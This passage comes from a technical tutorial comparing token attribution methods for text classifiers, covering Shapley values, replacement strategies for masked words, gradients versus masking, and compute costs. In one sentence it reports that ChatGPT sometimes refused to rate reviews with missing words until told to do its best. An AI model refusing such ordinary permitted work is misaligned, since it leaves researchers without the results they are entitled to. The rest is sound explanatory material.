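| lifeless, dull, film | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| lifeless, film, dull | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| film, dull, lifeless | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| film, lifeless, dull | 0.16 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| **Average** | **0.265** | **0.205** | **−0.030** |

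Each row adds up to 0.44, the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text, so the averages also add up to 0.44. Integrated gradients has the same property, called completeness, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls it local accuracy. LIME doesn't have this property. In the example, its constant term and three scores add up to 1.013, which can't be a probability, while the classifier's output is 0.94.

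Lundberg and Lee also want scores to be consistent. If the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every set of other words, the word's score should not fall. They used results from game theory to show that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that have both properties and give no credit to absent words.

Computing the values exactly requires the output for every subset of words. There are 8 subsets for three words and 1,048,576 for twenty, so most programs estimate the values instead. One way is to average over a random sample of word orders. Each new order requires at most $n - 1$ further runs, because all orders start with the empty text and end with the full one. The estimate can be poor if the sample is small. For example, the first two rows of the table alone would give "dull" a score of 0.36.

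Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but uses different weights. A text that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n - k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so in practice the fit must match those two outputs exactly. If the fit includes every subset and has no penalty, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In the example, all six partial texts have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.265, 0.205 and −0.030 again.

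KernelSHAP differs more from LIME on longer texts. With ten words, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a text that keeps either nine words or one, and 0.0014 to a text that keeps five. LIME's weights are 0.98 for nine words and 0.02 for one, so KernelSHAP relies much more on the classifier's response to isolated words. For long texts, KernelSHAP samples the subsets, and Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer classifier runs than sampling random word orders to reach similar accuracy.

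### Grouping neighbouring words

Lundberg and Lee released their methods as a software library called SHAP. Its documentation also describes Partition SHAP, which arranges the words in a tree of groups and divides the credit from the top down.

If "lifeless film" is a group, the first step treats it as a single unit. "Dull" adds 0.36 when it comes first and 0.16 when it comes second, so it scores the average, 0.26. The group adds 0.28 when it comes first and 0.08 when it comes second, so it scores 0.18. The second step divides this 0.18 between the two words by averaging what each adds over the four word orders that keep them next to each other. "Lifeless" gets 0.2075 and "film" gets −0.0275.

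The first step needs only four outputs. With a balanced tree, the number of runs for the whole procedure grows with the square of the number of words instead of exponentially. If the user limits the runs, the program may stop before dividing every group, and an undivided phrase then keeps its credit as a whole. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, this works well for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous passage.

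The scores now depend on the tree as well as on the classifier. Grouping "dull" with "lifeless" instead would change the score of "film" from −0.0275 to −0.035. The documentation calls the results Owen values, after a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that they should be called Winter values because the groups are nested.

### What to put in a word's place

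The table of eight outputs assumed that a word can simply be hidden, but a classifier can't read a text with a hole in it. Something must fill the gap, or the gap must close. Harbecke and Alt use the sentence "It 's a masterpiece." to show the difficulty, and the options for hiding its last word are these:

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It 's a ." | Breaks the grammar and shifts later words |
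| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's embedding | Belongs to no token, and requires access to the embeddings |
| Unknown token | The token for words outside the vocabulary | Rare in training, since most tokenizers split unfamiliar words into pieces |
| Mask token | The placeholder from pretraining | Normally absent from fine-tuning |
| Word from a language model | "It 's a classic ." or "It 's a failure ." | May add evidence of its own |

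The first four options produce inputs that differ from the classifier's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates to such inputs, and may be a poor measure of the word's real role.

BERT and similar models are trained on texts that contain the mask token, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked. LIME, however, removes slightly more than half of the distinct words on average, and computing Shapley values requires the model's output for a text with no visible words.

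Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It 's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and flips the label, so even "a" gets a high score. Deleting a word from a negative review leaves the label negative, so every word scores about zero. In both cases, the scores reflect how the classifier responds to bad grammar, whether or not the words express an opinion.

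Shapley values can also be distorted by the classifier's output for the empty text, in which every word is masked. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gave three mask tokens a probability of 0.90 for "negative" instead of 0.50, only because its training data contained no such input. Each word's effect when it is unmasked first would fall by 0.40, and each Shapley value by a third of that. "Dull" would drop from 0.265 to 0.132, "lifeless" from 0.205 to 0.072 and "film" from −0.030 to −0.163. "Film", the least informative word, would then have the largest absolute score. The leave-one-out scores would not change, because they never use the empty text, and LIME's would hardly change, because LIME gives it almost no weight.

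Unnatural text also complicates tests of faithfulness that remove highlighted words.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Harbecke and Alt's remedy is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. A language model gives each candidate $w$ a probability based on the rest of the sentence, and the score is the original output minus the weighted average of the outputs with the candidates in place:

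$$r_t = S(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus t})\, S(x_{t \to w})$$

Lundberg and Lee's theory similarly defines the output for a partly hidden input as the average over all inputs that share the visible part. Their practical versions simplify this, for example by drawing the hidden features from training data without regard to the visible ones, which would produce nonsense for text.

The remedy can change a score considerably. Harbecke and Alt used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and it correctly chose "negative". Deleting "forced" made little difference, since the rest of the sentence is clearly negative. They then had BERT suggest 100 replacements for "forced". With "cold" or "old", the probability of "negative" stayed at about 1, but with "warm", "nice" or "wonderful" it fell below 0.001. The replacements that came up at least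 twice make up 43 of the 100 draws, and the probability averages about 0.55 over those 43. On these draws alone, "forced" would score about 0.45.

That score compares "forced" with the words that might have stood in its place, rather than with no word at all. If the context makes the hidden word easy to guess, the replacements will mostly be the same word or a synonym, and an important word can score close to zero. Harbecke and Alt therefore describe the score as the value of the information that the word adds to its context. They also propose using the standard deviation of the outputs to measure how much the prediction depends on that position, regardless of which word is there.

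They compared their scores with ordinary leave-one-out scores on three tasks. When the leave-one-out scores came from deleting words, the average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. Replacing words with the unknown token gave slightly lower correlations. The choice of replacement matters, most of all for judging grammar, but we can't tell from correlations which scores are more faithful.

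The method needs up to 100 classifier runs per token instead of one, plus the language model's own runs. The language model's suggestions are also imperfect. Its most frequent replacement for "forced" was "familiar", which produces "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Harbecke and Alt expect its errors to grow with methods that hide many words at once, such as LIME or Shapley values, because less context remains.

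### Fluent rewrites

A large language model can fill many gaps at once and still write a readable sentence. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use one to replace LIME's deletions. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace.
2. Have the language model write exactly one new text for that choice. It must copy the kept words unchanged and fill the gaps with new ones.
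3. In half of the texts, ask for replacements that preserve the predicted class. In the other half, ask for replacements that push the text towards a different class.
4. Run the classifier on each new text.
5. Weight each text by its similarity to the original, and fit a linear model as in LIME.

The similarity is the average of two measures, one based on shared words and the other on embeddings of the whole sentence. For texts meant to change class, the instructions forbid synonyms of important words, because the language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great".

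This procedure keeps the other words unchanged, unlike an earlier method, LLiMe, in which the language model paraphrases freely. A paraphrase can alter vocabulary, tone and word order at once, and the linear model then can't separate their effects on the output.

Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 new texts per explanation, all generated in a single request. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining 150 short texts took just under 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, while LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours. However, a linear fit for a 20-word sentence has 21 unknown coefficients, so 20 texts can't determine them all and the result also depends on the penalty.

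Another problem is that a guess about which words matter helps shape the data used to compute the scores. To create the texts meant to change class, the procedure tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model substitutes words of opposite meaning. The scores matched human highlights better than LIME's did on all three tasks tested, but this is evidence of plausibility, and the same guess could have contributed to the match.

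### Training the classifier on masked text

A developer can train the classifier on masked text instead of making masked text look natural. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) do this during fine-tuning in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. The classifier is still trained to predict the right label, so it learns to classify texts with any part missing.

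They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic datasets, some runs of the larger model failed to train properly. They think better settings would fix this.

To check that the training had worked, they masked every token. This leaves only the length of the text, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. Classifiers trained on masked text matched that baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. A statistical test of the networks' internal activations also found that, with a few exceptions, partly masked texts were consistent with the training data only when training had included masking.

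This remedy adds no computation to each explanation, since leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values can all use the mask token as before. But the developer must be able to train the classifier, and the scores describe the newly trained version, so they do not explain predictions an older classifier has already made.

### Decoder models and closed interfaces

Most decoders, the large language models that predict the next token, have no mask token. The usual substitute is to delete the word, and another is to replace it with a placeholder written in ordinary text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mention a prompt from earlier work that warns the model that the content may contain redacted information marked "[REDACTED]". A placeholder keeps the gap visible, but it isn't neutral, because redaction is more common in secret and legal documents than in film reviews.

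A developer who controls the training has more options. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest masking random input tokens while a decoder continues to learn next-token prediction, though they did not test it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built the mask token into pretraining. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked, so a missing word is a normal input for it. This requires a full pretraining run on more than a trillion tokens, so it doesn't help someone explain an existing model.

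Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had neither gradients nor token probabilities when they scored film reviews with ChatGPT, so they asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They also told it to do its best even if the sentence made no sense, because it sometimes refused to judge reviews with missing words.

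The stated numbers were too coarse for leave-one-out, because most were round values such as 0.8 or 0.9 and removing one word often left them unchanged. The score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when the prompt asked for an explanation before the prediction, and for 54.5% when the prediction came first. In one review that began "One of the greatest", removing "greatest" lowered the number from 0.9 to 0.8. After further deletions, removing "One" lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model fills in missing words as a person does when reading past a typo. LIME hides more words at a time, but it took about 20 minutes per review even with the number of requests reduced to an average of 183.

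If the interface returns token probabilities, the log-odds of the label words give a much finer target. If it returns only sampled labels, a user can repeat the request and count the answers, but small effects will be hard to detect. When 80 of 100 answers are "negative", the standard error of that share is 0.04. Two such shares have to differ by more than about 0.11 before the difference can be distinguished from chance, so most of the leave-one-out scores in the three-word example would be too small to detect.

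Free-text answers have no label to count. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) swap a token for others with similar embeddings and collect several answers to each version of the prompt. They then check whether answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from one another. In one example, the answers to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The scores are unsigned, and swapping a decisive word for a near-synonym may hardly change the answer.

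## What each score measures

A gradient measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding, and masking measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. A word's gradient can be near zero even when masking the word would change the output a lot.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and each dollar in the second to $10. Someone who puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second ends up with $115,000. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would grow far more in the second. Yet the first contributed $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000. These contributions explain the total,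 while the gradient helps with deciding what to change.

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a review negative usually wants to know how much each word contributed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues observe that people care about the effect of removing a word or changing it substantially, and that a gradient predicts this effect only if the model is close to linear over a change of that size. Standard training does nothing to ensure this, and you can't tell from the gradient alone whether it is true.

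### Gradient times input as an estimate of masking

A Taylor approximation connects the two families. Suppose that only the embedding of token $t$ moves, by a small vector $\delta$. The target then changes by about $g_t \cdot \delta$, where $g_t$ is the token's gradient. Setting the embedding to zero means moving it by $\delta = -x_t$, so

$$S(x_{t \to 0}) \approx S(x) - g_t \cdot x_t$$

and therefore

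$$S(x) - S(x_{t \to 0}) \approx g_t \cdot x_t$$

The left side is the leave-one-out score, with a zero vector replacing the word's embedding, and the right side is gradient times input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input in this way. The approximation holds only for small changes to the embedding, and removing a whole embedding is rarely a small change.

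For a linear model, the gradient is the same however far the embedding moves. Let the target be $S = b + \sum_t w_t \cdot x_t$. The gradient at token $t$ is always $w_t$, so gradient times input is $w_t \cdot x_t$. Leave-one-out gives the same score because zeroing the embedding removes exactly this term from the sum. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients also give this score because they average a constant gradient, and Shapley values do because the word adds the same amount in every order.

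Ancona and colleagues studied five methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out. They proved that the sum of a method's scores predicts the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five methods give the same scores. One example was a very shallow network trained on IMDB film reviews. When they removed random sets of words, the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output was at its maximum for almost every size of set, and the five methods gave equivalent results. But a network like this treats each word independently of its context, so "good" counts the same after "not" as after "very".

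For a nonlinear model, the exact leave-one-out score depends on the average gradient as the word's embedding grows from zero to its full length while the other words stay fixed. Sequential integrated gradients computes this kind of average, but starts from a mask token instead of zero. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the word's full embedding.

For $S = x^2$ at $x = 1$, gradient times input is 2, but zeroing the input lowers the output by only 1, because the slope is smaller between 0 and 1 than at 1. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) instead expands the output around the masked input. To second order, the leave-one-out score is then the slope at the masked input times the change in the input, plus half the second derivative there times the square of the change. For $x^2$, this gives $0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 1^2 = 1$,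 which matches the actual drop in output.

A word can also be hidden by replacing it with a mask token instead of a zero vector. If the mask token has embedding $r$, the Taylor estimate becomes $g_t \cdot (x_t - r)$. For a token with the embedding (2, 1, 5) and the gradient (3, −4, 0), the estimated score is 2 with a zero vector but 7 with a mask token whose embedding is (1, 2, 0). Gradient times input and mask-token scores therefore measure the effects of different changes to the input, even if the model is linear. Deleting a word has no such estimate, because it shortens the text and shifts the later words instead of changing one embedding.

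For any replacement token, the estimated effect of the swap is at most the gradient norm multiplied by the distance between the two embeddings. A large norm means that some small movement of the word's embedding would change the output a lot, but removing the word may move the embedding in a quite different direction.

### Saturation, redundancy and interaction

Three small functions show where the scores differ. All inputs are 1 and the reference is 0, so gradient times input equals the gradient. The table gives the score of each input.

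| Function | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(5x) | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The function $\tanh(5x)$ rises steeply near zero but saturates, meaning that it becomes almost flat, by the time $x$ reaches 1. Its slope there is $5(1 - \tanh^2 5)$, or about 0.0009, but setting $x$ to 0 to remove the input lowers the output from 0.9999 to 0. In a review, a word such as "atrocious" might saturate a unit inside the network, so that a much weaker word would have had almost the same effect.

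Saturation can change the ranking of words as well as the size of their scores. If the target is $\tanh(5x_1) + 0.1x_2$, gradient times input gives 0.0009 to the first input and 0.1 to the second, while leave-one-out gives them 0.9999 and 0.1. Integrated gradients give the saturated input the right score, but only with enough steps, because most of the rise happens early in the path. The score for $\tanh(5x)$ is 0.875 with 20 evenly spaced points and 0.975 with 100.

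The gradient can also overstate an effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10 and then rises one for one. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, so removing the input changes the output by 0.01, but gradient times input gives 10.01. Just below the threshold, gradient times input gives 0.

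The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) represents redundant words. Either input alone can bring the output to its maximum of 1, so when both are present, slightly changing or removing one has no effect. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje also call this saturation, but it is a harder problem than tanh(5x) because both the gradient and leave-one-out fail. Both words score zero, so a reader would conclude that neither matters, yet removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. "Dull" and "lifeless" in the earlier three-word review come close to this case.

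Integrated gradients score these words correctly as a pair. As both inputs rise together from zero, the gradient for each is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, which averages to 0.5. Shapley values also give each word 0.5, because whichever word appears first adds 1, the other adds nothing, and the score is the average over the two orders.

The product x₁ · x₂ represents words that matter only together, such as "falls" and "apart" in "the plot falls apart". Removing either word takes the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that, when effects are measured from the fully masked input, a word's leave-one-out score contains its own effect plus the full effect of every interaction it takes part in. The more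 words an interaction involves, the more the total exceeds the output. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, each number gets a score of 24, and the total is 72.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit for x₁ · x₂ equally, but only when the reference lacks both words. When Sarpong and Commey change the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0), integrated gradients give 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. In the film review, this is like using "falls" alone as the reference, so "apart" gets all the credit because it is the only new word.

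Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same reference. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a zero reference. Integrated gradients give x₂ the whole score of 1, because x₂ is the smaller input all along the straight line from zero. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the minimum stays at zero if only one input changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje found that the simpler version of their method, DeepLIFT, also credits only the smaller input here, which hides the fact that both are needed.

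Ancona and colleagues saw the effect of such combinations in trained networks. Leave-one-out scores predicted the effect of removing one input perfectly, by definition, but their predictions got worse as more inputs were removed together. Integrated gradients worked better for larger sets. On one image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels with the highest leave-one-out scores lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it more.

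### A joke about a nap

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that runs several explanation methods on the same prediction. In one example, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, is fine-tuned to recognise sentiment and classifies the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!"

Most readers would take the sentence as a joke at the film's expense, but the classifier labels it "positive". Its printed output gives probabilities of 0.92 for "positive", 0.06 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "negative", although Attanasio and colleagues describe the prediction as negative in their text. All the scores below are for the class "positive". The last row compares each method's ranking with that of leave-one-out.

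| Token | Partition SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
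| **Rank correlation with leave-one-out** | 0.43 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.81 | 0.52 |

The methods may use different scales, so it is safest to compare scores only within a column. Partition SHAP gives 0.35 to each "great" and nothing to "nap". These scores fit the mistake well, and Attanasio and colleagues conclude that "great" pushes this classifier towards "positive" whatever the context.

The plain gradient gives its highest score to "nap". This may be because the two uses of "great" are partly redundant or saturated, so small changes to them have little effect, while a small change to "nap" could still move the output, but the table can't confirm this. A reader who took the gradient scores as reasons for the prediction would conclude that the classifier called the film good because of the word "nap".

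Gradient times input does worse at estimating the effect of masking. The rank correlation is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seven tokens make 21 pairs, so a correlation of −0.81 means that gradient times input and masking order 19 of them oppositely. The Taylor approximation is clearly inaccurate here. XLM-RoBERTa also normalises its summed input vectors as BERT does, which distorts gradient times input for the reason given earlier and may have contributed to the disagreement.

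For integrated gradients, the sign of a score matters more than its size. Every token has a negative score, and "nap" has the largest absolute score. A display of sizes alone would highlight "nap", but ranking the scores from highest to lowest puts "Great" at the top and "nap" at the bottom, much as Partition SHAP does. It is odd that every word counts against the class the model chose. By completeness, the reference input would have a higher output for "positive" than the sentence does, unless approximation error or the special tokens account for the difference.

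LIME and Partition SHAP both mask words, yet their scores for this sentence differ sharply. LIME's most negative score is for the second "great" and its most positive is for "nap". So the disagreement isn't simply between gradients and masking. This example is a single sentence, but Attanasio and colleagues also averaged results over ten posts labelled as hate speech. In those results, SHAP had the highest correlation with leave-one-out of any method, but only 0.41.

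### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

You et al. tested on whole datasets whether methods that work backwards through the network can substitute for leave-one-out. They focused mainly on relevance propagation, comparing AttnLRP with the simpler rules of Ali et al., which treat attention weights as constants.

They used two BERT classifiers already fine-tuned on film reviews, one on single sentences from SST and the other on the much longer reviews in IMDB. To get leave-one-out scores, they hid one token at a time using the attention mask, which makes the model ignore chosen positions, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and each method's scores, then averaged over the dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion.

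| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. Its scores hardly agreed with leave-one-out. Ali and colleagues' rules did best on both datasets, but a correlation of 0.52 is moderate, and their lead over AttnLRP on IMDB was negligible.

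You et al. then used the simpler treatment of attention in only some of BERT's twelve layers, to find where AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the most error. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while changing the first six raised it to only 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results don't support this well, because changing the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30, and changing only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

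The results for integrated gradients are hard to interpret. You et al. scaled each set of scores to sum to one before computing the correlation. If they divided by the plain sum, every set with a negative total had its signs reversed, and positive and negative correlations could have cancelled out in the average. A different reference input might also have given a different result.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effect of removing tokens in two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten randomly chosen examples for each model, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise has more influence. Most tokens in a long text such as an IMDB review probably matter little too, so low correlations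 there could partly reflect noise in the scores of unimportant tokens.

Because of redundancy, leave-one-out is not a true measure of importance, so low agreement with it does not by itself discredit a score. In a further test, You and colleagues removed tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. A good ranking gives a large gap. On IMDB, where they removed blocks of 16 tokens, the gap was 6.75 for Ali and colleagues' rules and 3.14 for leave-one-out. On SST the two were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.78.

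A likely explanation is that a long review states its opinion many times, so removing one token changes little. Leave-one-out scores are then small and noisy, just as both words score zero in min(1, x₁ + x₂). You and colleagues also note that hiding tokens may give BERT inputs unlike those it learned from, which would affect the leave-one-out scores too. Their correlations therefore measure how well each method predicts the effect of removing a single token. A method could do badly on that while still identifying the passages that jointly affect the prediction.

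### Which question each score answers

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats many of these methods as ways of fitting a linear model to the same classifier near the same input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. Some change the input continuously and match the classifier's slope, while others switch features on and off and match its output. On this view, two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

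| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in this word's embedding, in the direction with the most effect? |
| Gradient times input | How much would the output fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the current slope never changed? |
| Leave-one-out | How much would the output fall if only this word were hidden? |
| LIME | What weight does this word get in a linear model fitted to the outputs for partly deleted texts? |
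| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from the reference comes from this word if all the words change together along the path? |
| Shapley value | How much does this word add on average if the words appear one at a time in random order? |

Relevance propagation scores depend on the rules chosen for each layer, so the method is hard to place in the table. The scores equal leave-one-out scores in a linear network, but in a transformer they are approximations whose meaning is less clear.

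Ancona and colleagues recommend gradients for finding small changes that would alter a prediction, such as those an attacker might look for. In text, even that use needs a further check, because there may be no real word in the direction the gradient indicates. Someone who wants to divide the whole prediction among the words needs integrated gradients or Shapley values, and the division will depend on the reference.

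I think leave-one-out is the best way to find the effect of a single word, because it measures the effect directly instead of estimating it. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name influenced a classifier that screens job applications can replace the name and see whether the output changes. If the name appears five times, the auditor should replace all five at once, because the output may stay the same if any remain.

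## What each method costs to run

A plain gradient scores every word in one backward pass, while leave-one-out runs the classifier again for each word. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, we can assume a backward pass takes two, which Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* gives as the usual ratio for training. A plain gradient needs one of each, so it takes three units.

The assumption slightly overstates the compute that gradient methods need. According to JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to running large models, half the work of a backward pass in training is computing derivatives with respect to the weights. Word scores don't need those derivatives, so a program that skips them can cut the backward pass to about one unit and the plain gradient to two.

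### Counting passes

The table gives the cost in units for texts of three lengths, where $n$ is the number of words.

| Method | Formula | 50 words | 200 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 3 × 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 51 | 201 | 801 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 word orders | 25(n − 1) + 2 | 1,227 | 4,977 | 19,977 |

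Gradient methods sometimes take more compute than masking words. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes more than leave-one-out for any text shorter than 149 words. For a 20-word sentence, integrated gradients takes the equivalent of 150 forward passes, while leave-one-out takes 21.

The compute a gradient method needs also grows with the number of classes, because each class requires a separate backward pass. Leave-one-out takes 201 units on a 200-word text however many classes there are, since each masked run returns the outputs for all of them. With 100 classes, computing a plain gradient for each takes 1 + 2 × 100 = 201 units, the same as leave-one-out.

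Sequential integrated gradients are inefficient by this count. With 50 steps for each of 200 words, they take 30,000 units of computation, while the leave-one-out scores they approximate take only 201.

The computation a sampling method needs depends on how many samples the user chooses, and software defaults vary widely. The 25 word orders in the table are the default for *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, an open-source library from Facebook. For KernelSHAP, SHAP defaults to 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or 2,448 for 200 words, while Captum's *kernel shap* defaults to 50. Fifty outputs can't determine 200 word scores, so anyone who keeps that default on a long review gets a poor estimate.

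Captum can also compute exact Shapley values by going through every word order, but its documentation recommends this only for fewer than about seven features. Seven words would take 35,280 evaluations, even though they have only 128 subsets.

### How the cost grows with length

Each pass takes longer on a longer text, and masking methods may also need more passes. The compute for one pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Attention adds a term that grows with the square of that number, but this term is small for texts of a few hundred tokens.

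A plain gradient takes about 4 times as long to compute for an 800-word text as for a 200-word one. Leave-one-out takes about 16 times as long, because it needs 4 times as many passes and each pass takes 4 times as long. Shapley sampling with a fixed number of word orders also takes about 16 times as long, for the same reason.

LIME's compute seems to grow as slowly as the gradient's only because the table fixes the number of samples at 1,000. The linear model has 201 coefficients to fit for a text of 200 distinct words and 801 for one of 800, so with the same 1,000 samples, the scores for the longer text will be much noisier. Making them equally reliable requires more samples, and therefore more compute.

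Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured this growth on BERT in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. Leave-one-out took about 12 times as many operations as a plain gradient on sentence pairs averaging 27 tokens, and about 120 times as many on film reviews averaging 835 tokens. For Shapley sampling, the ratios were about 330 and 4,550.

Only the ratios are usable, since the absolute operation counts are far too low for a network of BERT's size. The ratio of 12 agrees well with the 9 to 14 expected from counting passes, where the exact value depends on how much computation the backward pass takes. The ratio of 120 is lower than expected, since even a review cut to BERT's 512-token limit should give at least 170. LIME's ratios are stranger still, at about 4 on the sentence pairs and 570 on tweets, even though the tweets were shorter. These figures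 show that the gap widens with length, but they are too rough to predict a particular running time.

### Batching, reuse and early stopping

Batching means sending several inputs through the model together. It doesn't change the number of passes, but it can make them finish much sooner because a single short text leaves much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. Masked texts are easy to batch because none depends on the result of another. However, Captum's Shapley sampling processes one masked version of each text at a time by default, so users get this speedup only if they change the setting.

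The points on the path of integrated gradients can also share a batch, because they are all known in advance. In an experiment on images, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that total time still grew linearly with the number of steps. Methods that use the gradient at one point to choose the next cannot batch these points, so they need a separate forward and backward pass for every step.

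Large language models that read from left to right allow a further saving in computation. Masking word 150 doesn't affect what the model computes for the first 149 words, so a program can store and reuse those results. *AttriBoT* (2024), which applies leave-one-out to the passages in a prompt, calculates that this halves the computation. The method doesn't work for BERT, because what BERT computes for each word depends on the words on both sides.

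*AttriBoT* also scores groups of passages first, then individual passages only within the most important groups. For a 200-word review, one could remove 20 ten-word groups in turn, keep the two most important, and then remove their 20 words one by one. That takes 42 runs instead of 201, and half of them are on a much shorter text. If several groups repeat the same opinion, however, the first stage may discard all of them.

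Early stopping helps only methods that sample. shapr's *general usage*, the guide to a Shapley package for R, describes a rule that stops when every score's standard deviation falls below 2% of the range of the scores. A text with a few clear-cut words may reach that threshold quickly, but the rule can also increase the number of passes. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If 25 word orders leave an error of 4%, reaching 2% takes about 100 orders, or 20,000 passes for a 200-word text.

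### Times on a large language model

Huang and Chan timed several methods on IMDb film reviews while testing how faithful the methods were. They used one GPU with 48 GB of memory and two language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average seconds per review.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
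| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
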